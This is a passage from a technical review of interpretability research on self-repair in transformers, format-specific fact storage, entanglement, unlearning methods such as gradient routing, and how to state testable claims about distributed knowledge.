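The first is a true backup, which does little until the main component fails. The best-known case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing its three main heads lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every test that removes or examines one component of the intact model. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone. It ranks a known backup above another head 94 percent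 of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. These results show that transformers can have backups, but because the task copies a name from the prompt, they don't show that transformers have backups for facts.

The second cause is that a later component stops opposing the one that was removed. Suppose one component adds 4 to the correct logit and a later one always subtracts half of that, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 4. Half of the loss appears to have been repaired, even though no other component could supply the answer. McGrath and colleagues found this in late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that token is removed.

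The third is normalization, which divides the stream by its overall size before the unembedding. If removing a head makes the stream 2 percent shorter, every remaining contribution grows by about 2 percent. A token with a logit of 15 would gain 0.3, as much as the entire self-repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects to normalization. They also found that the amount of repair varies widely between tokens and sometimes exceeds the original loss.

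Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened the signal in these neurons. A dormant backup should stay inactive until the signal falls far enough, whereas a component that opposes the signal should respond in proportion to each reduction. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

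This is good evidence for opposition on that task, but the researchers chose the 81 components because they write words related to truth or falsity, so other components may behave differently. The neurons that carry the verdict also do so for many statements, so they can't be where the model stores any particular fact. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both mechanisms together in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the opposing heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer and backup heads contributed more.

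### The same fact in different formats

A model can also use different sets of components to recall the same fact for different kinds of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether models retrieve a fact from the same place when they complete a sentence, answer an open question, choose from several options or judge a statement true or false.

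The researchers first tracked 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. If all formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be retrievable in any other format it has learned. The researchers counted a format as learned once the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9 percent of 1,031 fact-format pairs, the model could not yet retrieve the fact in that format by the expected checkpoint. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 percent.

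A single memory that strengthens gradually could explain these failures without separate stores. It could support multiple-choice answers first, since recognizing "Paris" takes a weaker memory than producing it. The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that the model could produce in its own words carried over to other formats in 40 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 percent for facts it could only recognize. These ranges exclude true-or-false questions, where both rates were higher.

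The second experiment looks for the components themselves. For each pair of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Training rewards a mask for meeting three conditions:

- Necessity: setting the selected components to zero should destroy the answer.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replace the subject with meaningless letters, then restore only the selected components' activations from a normal run. The answer should return.
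- Specificity: neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format or the same fact in other formats.

The researchers tested the masks on phrasings and facts they had not used in training. In a representative case, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask lowered accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format, and changed accuracy on everything else by at most 8 percent. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. The researchers had required the masks for different formats to be disjoint, but when they dropped this requirement, the masks still shared only about 5 percent of their neurons.

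Elhelo and colleagues argue that this rules out a shared store with a separate readout for each format. Removing part of the store should harm the fact in every format, and removing a readout should harm every fact in that format. However, a mask could remove a little of the store and a little of the readout. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever a signal exceeds 6, and the signal is normally 10. If the mask's damage to the store and its damage to the readout each lower the signal by 3, the target fact in the target format drops to 4 and fails. The same fact in other formats, and other facts in the same format, lose only 3 and are still answered correctly at 7.

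The sufficiency results are harder to explain this way. If the restored components supported the fact in every format, restoring them should have brought back the answer in other formats too, but it mostly didn't. So there is fairly good evidence that some components serve a particular fact in a particular format, although the necessity results alone would not establish this.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, made up for much of the damage. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the mask for the format being tested lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when it answered directly, but by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. Removing masks for other formats did more harm when the model reasoned. The most damaging of these removals lowered accuracy by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning, compared with at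 most 8 percent for direct answers. We would expect both results if the model retrieves the fact through several formats when it reasons. Longer outputs also give an intervention more chances to cause a mistake, which could account for part of the second result.

### What the entanglement score counts

Elhelo and colleagues summarize each mask with an entanglement score, Ent, which is the average of three numbers:

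Ent = [(1 − target drop) + change on other facts + change in other formats] / 3

The target drop is the share of the original above-chance accuracy that removing the mask destroys. The other two terms are average absolute changes, also relative to the original accuracy. A score of 0 means that removal destroys the target completely and changes nothing else.

Suppose removing a mask produces a target drop of 0.6, a change of 0.03 on other facts and a change of 0.05 in other formats. The score is (0.4 + 0.03 + 0.05)/3, or 0.16. Five sixths of it comes from the first term, which means that the score mostly reflects incomplete suppression of the target and not damage to anything else. Very different results can have the same score:

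| Target drop | Change on other facts | Change in other formats | Ent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The researchers include the first term because training penalizes a mask for harming other facts and formats. If the target shares components with them, the mask may have to leave those components intact, which prevents it from fully suppressing the target. The overlap would then show up as a weak target drop instead of as collateral damage. But a weak drop can also mean that a backup supplied the answer or that training didn't find the best mask, so the three terms are worth reporting separately.

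The average score was 0.21 for formats in which the model picks or judges an answer and 0.11 for those in which it produces one. True-or-false questions had the highest average, at 0.25. Because these averages include the first term, they don't by themselves show that removing a true-or-false mask does more damage in other formats. More direct evidence comes from a separate experiment on pairs of formats in OLMo-2-7B, in which removing masks for picking or judging an answer generally did more damage in other formats than removing masks for producing one.

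### Small sets and spare copies

A small set of components can be sufficient for a fact even if the model has other ways to retrieve it. Suppose neurons A and B can each write enough of the "Paris" direction to produce the answer. If both are disrupted, restoring A alone brings the answer back, so A is sufficient, but removing only A from the intact model doesn't change the answer because B still produces it. A researcher who ran only the restoration test would wrongly conclude that the fact depends on one neuron.

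The pair A and B would pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity whether they were redundant copies or the model needed both at once. Distinguishing these cases requires removing A and B separately, as described earlier.

Some earlier work reports that separate sets of neurons can encode the same fact. Elhelo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yuheng Chen and others, which calls these sets "degenerate knowledge neurons", and a 2025 follow-up that links this redundancy to robustness against altered prompts. Elhelo and colleagues' own masks don't show how many such sets a fact has, even within one format. To count them, they propose repeating the search for the same fact and format while excluding the components already found. Each new set that passes the tests would be evidence of another copy of the fact.

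## What controlled training shows about shared knowledge and collateral damage

Removing knowledge from a trained model, called unlearning, usually harms some of the knowledge researchers want to keep. An obvious explanation for this collateral damage is entanglement: if biology and chemistry share representations or parameters, it should be hard to remove one without affecting the other. Most evidence for this used to come from models that were already trained, where it is difficult to tell whether sharing causes the damage or merely accompanies it. Researchers have since trained models on the same text but varied how much two subjects share, then tried to remove one subject from each model.

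### What finished models leave open

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied entanglement in image classifiers. They chose sets of 3,000 training images for a classifier to forget and compared them with the images it should retain. Their score uses the embedding of each image, which is its vector just before the output layer:

VES = (Vᵣ + Vₛ) / [½(‖μᵣ − μ‖² + ‖μₛ − μ‖²)]

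Here μᵣ and μₛ are the mean embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and μ is the mean over all the images. Vᵣ and Vₛ measure each set's spread as the average squared distance from its mean. Later work calls this measure the Variance Entanglement Score (VES). If the two sets are the same size and their means are a distance D apart, the score simplifies to 4(Vᵣ + Vₛ)/D², so doubling D divides it by four.

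Two sets can have a high VES and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two equally large sets each have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one axis, and their averages are one unit apart on it. A linear probe could separate them almost perfectly. But if each set also has a variance of 1 along each of 1,000 other axes, the score is about 8,000. VES measures how activations are arranged, unlike the Ent score in the previous section, which measures what happens after a removal.

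Every unlearning algorithm that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on sets with higher scores. But they varied the scores by ranking images by distance from the average embedding and taking sets from different parts of the ranking. The images in these sets may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how typical they were. Zhao and colleagues also found that images the model had memorized more strongly were harder to unlearn.

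Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked which facts a language model still recalls after unlearning. They measured entanglement using text about the subject, not the model itself. For the Harry Potter books and US senators, they built a graph linking entities that appear together in the text. A prompt's entanglement score is the sum of 0.85ʰ over all its mentions of entities, where h is the number of links from the mentioned entity to the nearest main character or prominent senator.

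Before unlearning, the four tested models recalled facts more often on high-scoring prompts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic answers instead of the real ones, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another, which directly lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Models were therefore more likely to still recall well-connected facts than other facts after the first method, and less likely after the second.

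Shah and colleagues also trained several predictors of whether a model would recall a fact. The best, a random forest, reached an AUROC of 0.834 on new prompts. Its inputs included the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt as well as entanglement, so the score doesn't measure the effect of entanglement alone. The data included answers from before unlearning, so part of the task was to tell intact models from unlearned ones.

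To test for causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote low-scoring prompts to name more entities, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Recall rose from 11 to 69 percent under the first method and fell from 13 to 4 percent under the second. Since the model was the same for both versions of a prompt, this shows that wording affects leakage. To learn what would have happened if the model had stored the facts with less overlap, researchers would need another model, trained on the same text, that stores them that way.

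### Choosing which parameters learn

Gradient routing is a way to train such a model. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every parameter, which the optimizer uses to change that parameter so that the model predicts the example better. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it. The whole model still makes the prediction, but only the parameters that receive a gradient learn from the example.

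"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" describes an experiment in which a model with 303 million parameters was trained on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", gradients were blocked on every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the token whose unembedding vector lay closest to that coordinate's axis was "California". Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were close behind, although their gradients had not been restricted in this way. Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California. The axes of the residual stream are normally close to arbitrary, but training gave this one a specific meaning.

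Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related, unrouted data "absorption". They propose that routing a few examples to one part of the network creates features there that also help predict related text, even when no mask applies. Because those features already make the prediction error small, the rest of the network receives little gradient to learn them. Consistent with this explanation, absorption didn't occur in a competing design that switches the special module off on unlabeled text, so its features can't help predict that text.

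They also tried to confine knowledge of virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology papers related to weapons risks, but by 1.9 on general web text. The loss was higher on biology than on general text, relative to its original level, only after they briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and then on two of the biology papers to see whether the knowledge would return. It remained 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on general text. The routing concentrated virology in those neurons, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

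### Biology in 64 neurons per layer

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. The label on each article determines which parameters it updates:

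| Training text | Prediction uses | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labeled as biology | All parameters | Biology parameters only |
| A random 10 percent of other articles | All except the biology parameters | All except the biology parameters |
| The remaining 90 percent | All parameters | All parameters |

The step in the second row trains the model to work without the biology parameters, so that deleting them later does less harm. SGTM masks parameter gradients, whereas the earlier method masked activation gradients, which also disturbed learning in other parameters and still let the routed text change the write vectors of neurons outside the reserved set.

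After deleting the biology parameters, Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with models trained without the biology articles. At any given loss on other subjects, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology, probably because filtering by article leaves in the biology that appears in articles on other subjects. SGTM needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

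The model was also slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. When trained further on a mixture that was half biology, it took 350 steps to recover its biology performance, the same number as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. A model unlearned with RMU, a common method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the text to be forgotten, took 50 steps.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller experiment. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled. The model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask, but after the reserved parameters were deleted, it knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1 percent of what it could have learned from the unmasked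 text had therefore ended up outside the reserved parameters. This share was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

Gradient routing now works in much larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used it to train removable modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics in models of up to 5 billion parameters. After a module was removed, the models closely matched ones never trained on that module's subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the method to 32 billion parameters by routing gradients into small add-on modules while the original model stays fixed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses similar masks to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model.

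### Six models of the same encyclopedia

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used SGTM only to make models in which biology overlaps less with other subjects, and kept the biology parameters in place. They trained six models with the same 254-million-parameter design on the same Wikipedia text. The models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps and ordinary training before that.

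To check that this changed the overlap, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over a passage of text and scaled the result to length one. They then compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects using VES, maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar the vectors are within each group with how similar they are between groups. Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto random directions (512 here) and measures how far one group's projected values would have to move to match the other's.

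Biology separated from the other subjects on all three measures as p increased. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the six models are closer to two clusters of three than to six even steps. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared the retained subjects with medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology. These two groups also moved apart, by a quarter to a third as much as biology did, even though SGTM treats them the same way. Absorption would explain this, since articles on medicine contain unlabeled biology.

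They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared how much the loss on the retained articles had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

- Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict biology worse and other text better, with more weight on the biology tokens it predicts most confidently. The retain cost was about 4 times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary one.
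- Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains on the retained text while pushing all the weights away from their starting values. The cost was 1.3 times lower, and the error bars overlap.
- RMU pushes the activations in layer 7 toward random directions on biology text and keeps them close to their original values on retained text. The cost was about 4 times lower here too, but from a much smaller base, since RMU did little damage to any of the models.

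WDR never uses biology text, which may be why separating biology made less difference to it. With RMU, the model with p = 20 percent did about as well as the most separated models, although its activations put it in the less separated cluster. This weakens the link between RMU's results and the measured separation. On the subjects close to biology, which none of the methods was meant to protect, the results for WGA and WDR were similar to those for the retained subjects, while the results for RMU had no clear order.

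This is the most direct evidence so far that sharing causes collateral damage. The training text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. But the training procedure varied, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed other properties too. A likely one is where biology knowledge is stored, because SGTM concentrates it in a few parameters as well as separating it in the final layer. Either change could make the knowledge easier to remove. Both count as less sharing in a broad sense, but the three measures capture only the separation in the final layer.

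Chance differences between the six models could also account for some of the pattern, because the error bars come from repeating the unlearning with five random seeds, not from training each model several times. The models are small, so the result may not extend to larger ones. Biology is also a whole domain, so the result provides little evidence about how entangled one fact is with another. The measurements average over a passage, which hides overlap between individual tokens, and they use the final layer, which may not be representative of layer 7, where RMU acts. They show only how much each model changed relative to the ordinary one, so they support comparisons of how entangled biology is in different models, but not claims about how entangled it is in absolute terms.

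### Where the knowledge is and where unlearning acts

If we know which parameters hold a model's knowledge of a subject, restricting unlearning to those parameters might avoid collateral damage. This is hard to test in an ordinary model because no one knows the true location, and using an attribution method to define it would only show whether other methods agree with that one. Several teams have therefore put new knowledge into parameters they chose.

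Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on questions and answers about fictitious authors. They first trained each model on the facts it should keep. They then picked a random 10 percent of the write vectors in its MLPs and taught it a second set of facts by changing only those vectors. Finally, they tried to make it forget the second set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

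The choice made almost no difference to the balance between forgetting and retention across four unlearning methods and two models, and none of the differences came close to statistical significance. With five random seeds per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the average differences were also small and went in both directions. Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs to match those of the model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong write vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

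This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work, probably because a change in one layer can cancel what other layers contribute. But canceling a fact is different from removing it, and Lee and colleagues measured only the balance between forgetting and retention, so their results don't show how easily the facts would return.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did test whether they return. Its researchers trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5 percent of the weights, while ordinary text continued to update all the weights. They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and scored each method by how well its changes singled out the weights that held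 those groups' details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses, while a method that had been told which weights to change scored 0.915, as expected. The existing method suppressed the addresses nearly as well, but the informed method leaked the fewest after the researchers trained the models on other people's details and questioned them repeatedly. For phone and driver's license numbers, the two methods resisted this attack equally well. They also had different training objectives, so the informed method's advantage for email addresses may not come entirely from knowing which weights to change. The cleanest test would run the same objective on the right weights and on random ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and then measure how much of the suppressed information returns.

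Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, provide evidence from facts that models learned in ordinary training. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model associates with 16 or 64 athletes. One method edited only the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rises quickly, on the theory that the model looks up the fact there. Another edited components that causal tracing selected for their effect on the answer. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. On that untrained half, the models recovered about 20 percent of the lost accuracy after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing.

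The edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. Causal tracing may favor components that turn stored information into an answer, and disrupting those leaves the model able to use the information when a question is asked in another format. But Guo and colleagues don't know where the information is actually stored, and the advantage was small when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once.

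Together, the localization studies suggest that where unlearning acts affects whether knowledge stays removed more than it affects how much collateral damage the removal does. This is compatible with the result for the six Wikipedia models, since Lee and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied where unlearning acted, while Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and didn't give the unlearning methods the location of its biology knowledge.

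### How much of the sharing comes from training

The six Wikipedia models have the same architecture and learned from the same articles, yet biology is more separate in some than in others. Sharing between biology and other subjects therefore depends partly on training, not only on how the subjects are related. Roland and colleagues can adjust the sharing by changing the probability that text on a special subject updates the shared parameters as well as that subject's module. Raising this probability makes the model better at the subject but spreads more of that knowledge outside the module, so more of it remains when the module is removed.

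In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that are always active and 8,000 others. Each article activates its own random set of 100 from those 8,000. Details found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's 100 neurons, because updates from other articles interfere less there than in the neurons that are always active.

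To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues stop using its set of neurons and activate the set for the most similar remaining article. The model then mostly lost facts found only in the removed article and largely kept facts that also appear elsewhere. Two standard gradient-based methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. Each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share an average of only 1.25 of their 100 neurons. An article's facts can therefore be easy to remove even though it shares each of its neurons with other articles.

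Some collateral damage would remain however a model was trained. When Shilov and colleagues left biology articles out of training, the model's loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science was higher than when they included them. The model had missed text that would have helped with those subjects, so the damage didn't come from a failure to disentangle biology from them. Cloud and colleagues likewise expect that removing one capability must sometimes harm others that depend on it. To measure the damage an unlearning method itself causes, researchers need to compare the result with a model trained without the removed material, as Ghosal and colleagues did. Comparing it only with the original model would also count losses that retraining from scratch can't avoid.

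## How to word claims that knowledge is distributed or entangled

Some claims about distributed knowledge are true of any network, so no experiment could count against them. Others may be false because they go beyond the experimental evidence. More specific wording helps in both cases and often requires no new data.

### Claims that are always true

"Knowledge of France is distributed" means little unless the writer names the units. Even a random direction has weight on many coordinates of the residual stream, as we saw with the participation ratio. The claim is more informative if the units are MLP neurons, but readers still can't tell whether it is about spread, dimension, sharing or redundancy.

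"Information about X is present in the activations" is nearly always true for another reason, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* explains. Let S be a sentence, R(S) its activations and T some property of it, such as the part of speech of its third word. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. If no two sentences have the same activations, then

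I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The first inequality holds because computing R(S) from S can't add information about T. The second holds for the same reason, since S can be computed from R(S). All three quantities are therefore equal, so a perfect probe would measure how well the sentence determines T, which is a fact about language rather than the network.

That argument assumes that activations are unique. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for almost every setting of the weights, a transformer that predicts the next token produces different vectors at the last token for different prompts. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a function of the weights. If all the network's parts are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU and softmax satisfy, this function is either zero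 everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore produce different vectors for different prompts with probability one, and the researchers show that gradient descent preserves this.

Someone could create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding, and most language models train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so tests on real models matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 small, by trying candidates for each token until one reproduced the recorded vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds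 that models are invertible only on text inputs, not on arbitrary vectors.

The theorem holds both before and after training. In an untrained transformer, the last vector for "The capital of France is" identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the answer. The claim "information about Paris is present" is therefore true even of a network that has learned nothing.

A useful claim is about how easily a stated kind of probe can read the information, compared with a baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer, so a difference can exist without being easy to read. The baseline matters too. In "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure", BERT's activations predicted parts of speech better than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five of eleven languages.

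"The features overlap" is true of almost any two directions, because the chance that two random directions are exactly perpendicular is zero. The claim needs to state how large the overlap is and how it compares with the overlap expected by chance.

The claim "entanglement causes collateral damage" is circular if the entanglement score is calculated from the damage, as the Ent score partly is. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this by measuring entanglement from activations before removing anything, using the Variance Entanglement Score and two other measures. Their experiment could have refuted the claim, because the more separated models could have suffered as much damage as the others.

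### Claims that go further than the evidence

When a method fails to separate two kinds of knowledge, the evidence usually supports only a statement that the named method, applied to a named model, did a certain amount of damage. Researchers sometimes conclude from such a failure that the two kinds "cannot be separated", but it may be due to the method or the model. In BERT, for example, LEACE hid parts of speech from linear probes where INLP had not. Models trained on the same articles can also differ in how separate their knowledge of biology is.

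Decoding "Paris" from activations doesn't show which weights store the fact. Restoring a component's activations shows that the component is sufficient to recover the answer, but the fact may also be present elsewhere in the model.

Results also may not extend beyond the models, entities and question formats tested. The best evidence for entity cells comes from one model and 200 popular entities, so it is weak evidence about obscure villages or other models. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different components for the same fact in different formats, so a finding based on sentence completion may not hold for multiple-choice questions.

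### The right answer through the wrong pathway

Perhaps the hardest mistake to notice is treating the effect of an intervention as evidence of how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The input affects the output only through h₃, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

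Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the patch also changes h₂. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as intended, although the network never uses this direction to carry x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the name that hasn't been repeated. They looked for the order of the names with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. Patching along a direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but replacing all of that MLP's activations didn't reduce the preference at all.

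This is possible because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test. Its effect was 140.7 percent, meaning the preference reversed on average, and fell only to 127.5 percent.

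They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. This may be another reason causal tracing doesn't predict where edits work.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. They show that even h₃, the direction that carries the signal, can fail the test. After they remove the part of h₃ that can't affect the output, patching with the rest moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

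This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. When rescaled to length one, both this remainder and the misleading direction's remainder move the output to 5. At its reduced length, the misleading direction's remainder gives 2.6. The tiny network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and both remainders lie along that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, and the comparison in GPT-2 is better evidence.

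Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from real models. They regard the MLP patch as a null result because it changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so shifting the preference by half is significant even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in the experiments on facts was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may not apply to any others. This is a strong objection to treating those directions as representations of knowledge.

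The two teams agree more about GPT-2 than the word "illusion" suggests. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues also found information about the order of the names in the layer 8 residual stream and hardly any in the MLP. A careful writer would report what the patch did to the output and then give separate evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary text.

Interventions often produce activations that ordinary text doesn't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this for DAS, patching along a difference in means, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions. It can happen even when every value comes from a real input. If normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the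 disc. Grant and colleagues note that the divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but can mislead if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

To test how often searches find such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted some in four models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off after a patch to see whether the patch's success depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range. Between 81 and 100 percent of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways.

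On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched activation is from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying these successes. A better check was to hold later neurons within their ranges on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. But this check was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

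The planted pathways show that a search can exploit a hidden route if one exists, but they don't show that such routes are common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30 percent when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

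### The parts of a testable claim

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For claims about distributed or entangled knowledge, this means specifying:

- the knowledge, as a set of facts, questions or texts that someone else could use
- whether the claim is about weights or activations
- the units, such as MLP neurons, directions in the stream or latents of a particular dictionary
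- the measure, including how the researchers found the units
- the threshold for calling the result "distributed", "shared" or "entangled"
- the baseline, meaning the value to expect without the claimed relationship
- the model, layer, token position and form of the prompt
- a result that would refute the claim

For example, "biology and chemistry are entangled in Llama 3.1 8B" could be reworded as "In layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the mean activations for biology and chemistry articles, measured relative to the average over all subjects, have a higher cosine similarity than 95 percent of pairs of other subjects." A cosine similarity at the 60th percentile would refute this. The claim is only about activations, so it can't be used to predict what will happen if someone tries to remove the model's knowledge of biology.

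Results can depend heavily on the threshold. Elhelo and colleagues followed two models through training and counted a fact as known when the average probability of the answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6. In the larger model, 50.3 percent of the fact-format pairs they tested failed to appear by the expected checkpoint. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowered the failure rate to 33.5 percent but also left fewer pairs to test. In the smaller model, the rate stayed between 47.9 and 50.9 percent.

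Their statistical test is a good example of stating a claim so that evidence could refute it. They reason that if a model has one store for each fact, the log-probability of the right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. Changing the format should then shift the log-probability by the same amount for every fact. The smaller model failed this test at every checkpoint, and by the end of training, interactions between facts and formats explained 23 percent of the variance.

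An interaction between fact and format refutes the additive model, but a single store could still produce one. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so an easier format may help a weakly remembered fact a lot and a well-remembered one very little. It is therefore safer to write "the effect of format differs between facts" than "the model has separate stores".

### Is a cosine of 0.05 large?

Suppose two concept directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream have a cosine of 0.05. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, so 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. Only about one random pair in 700 would have a cosine at least that far from zero, so the overlap is statistically significant.

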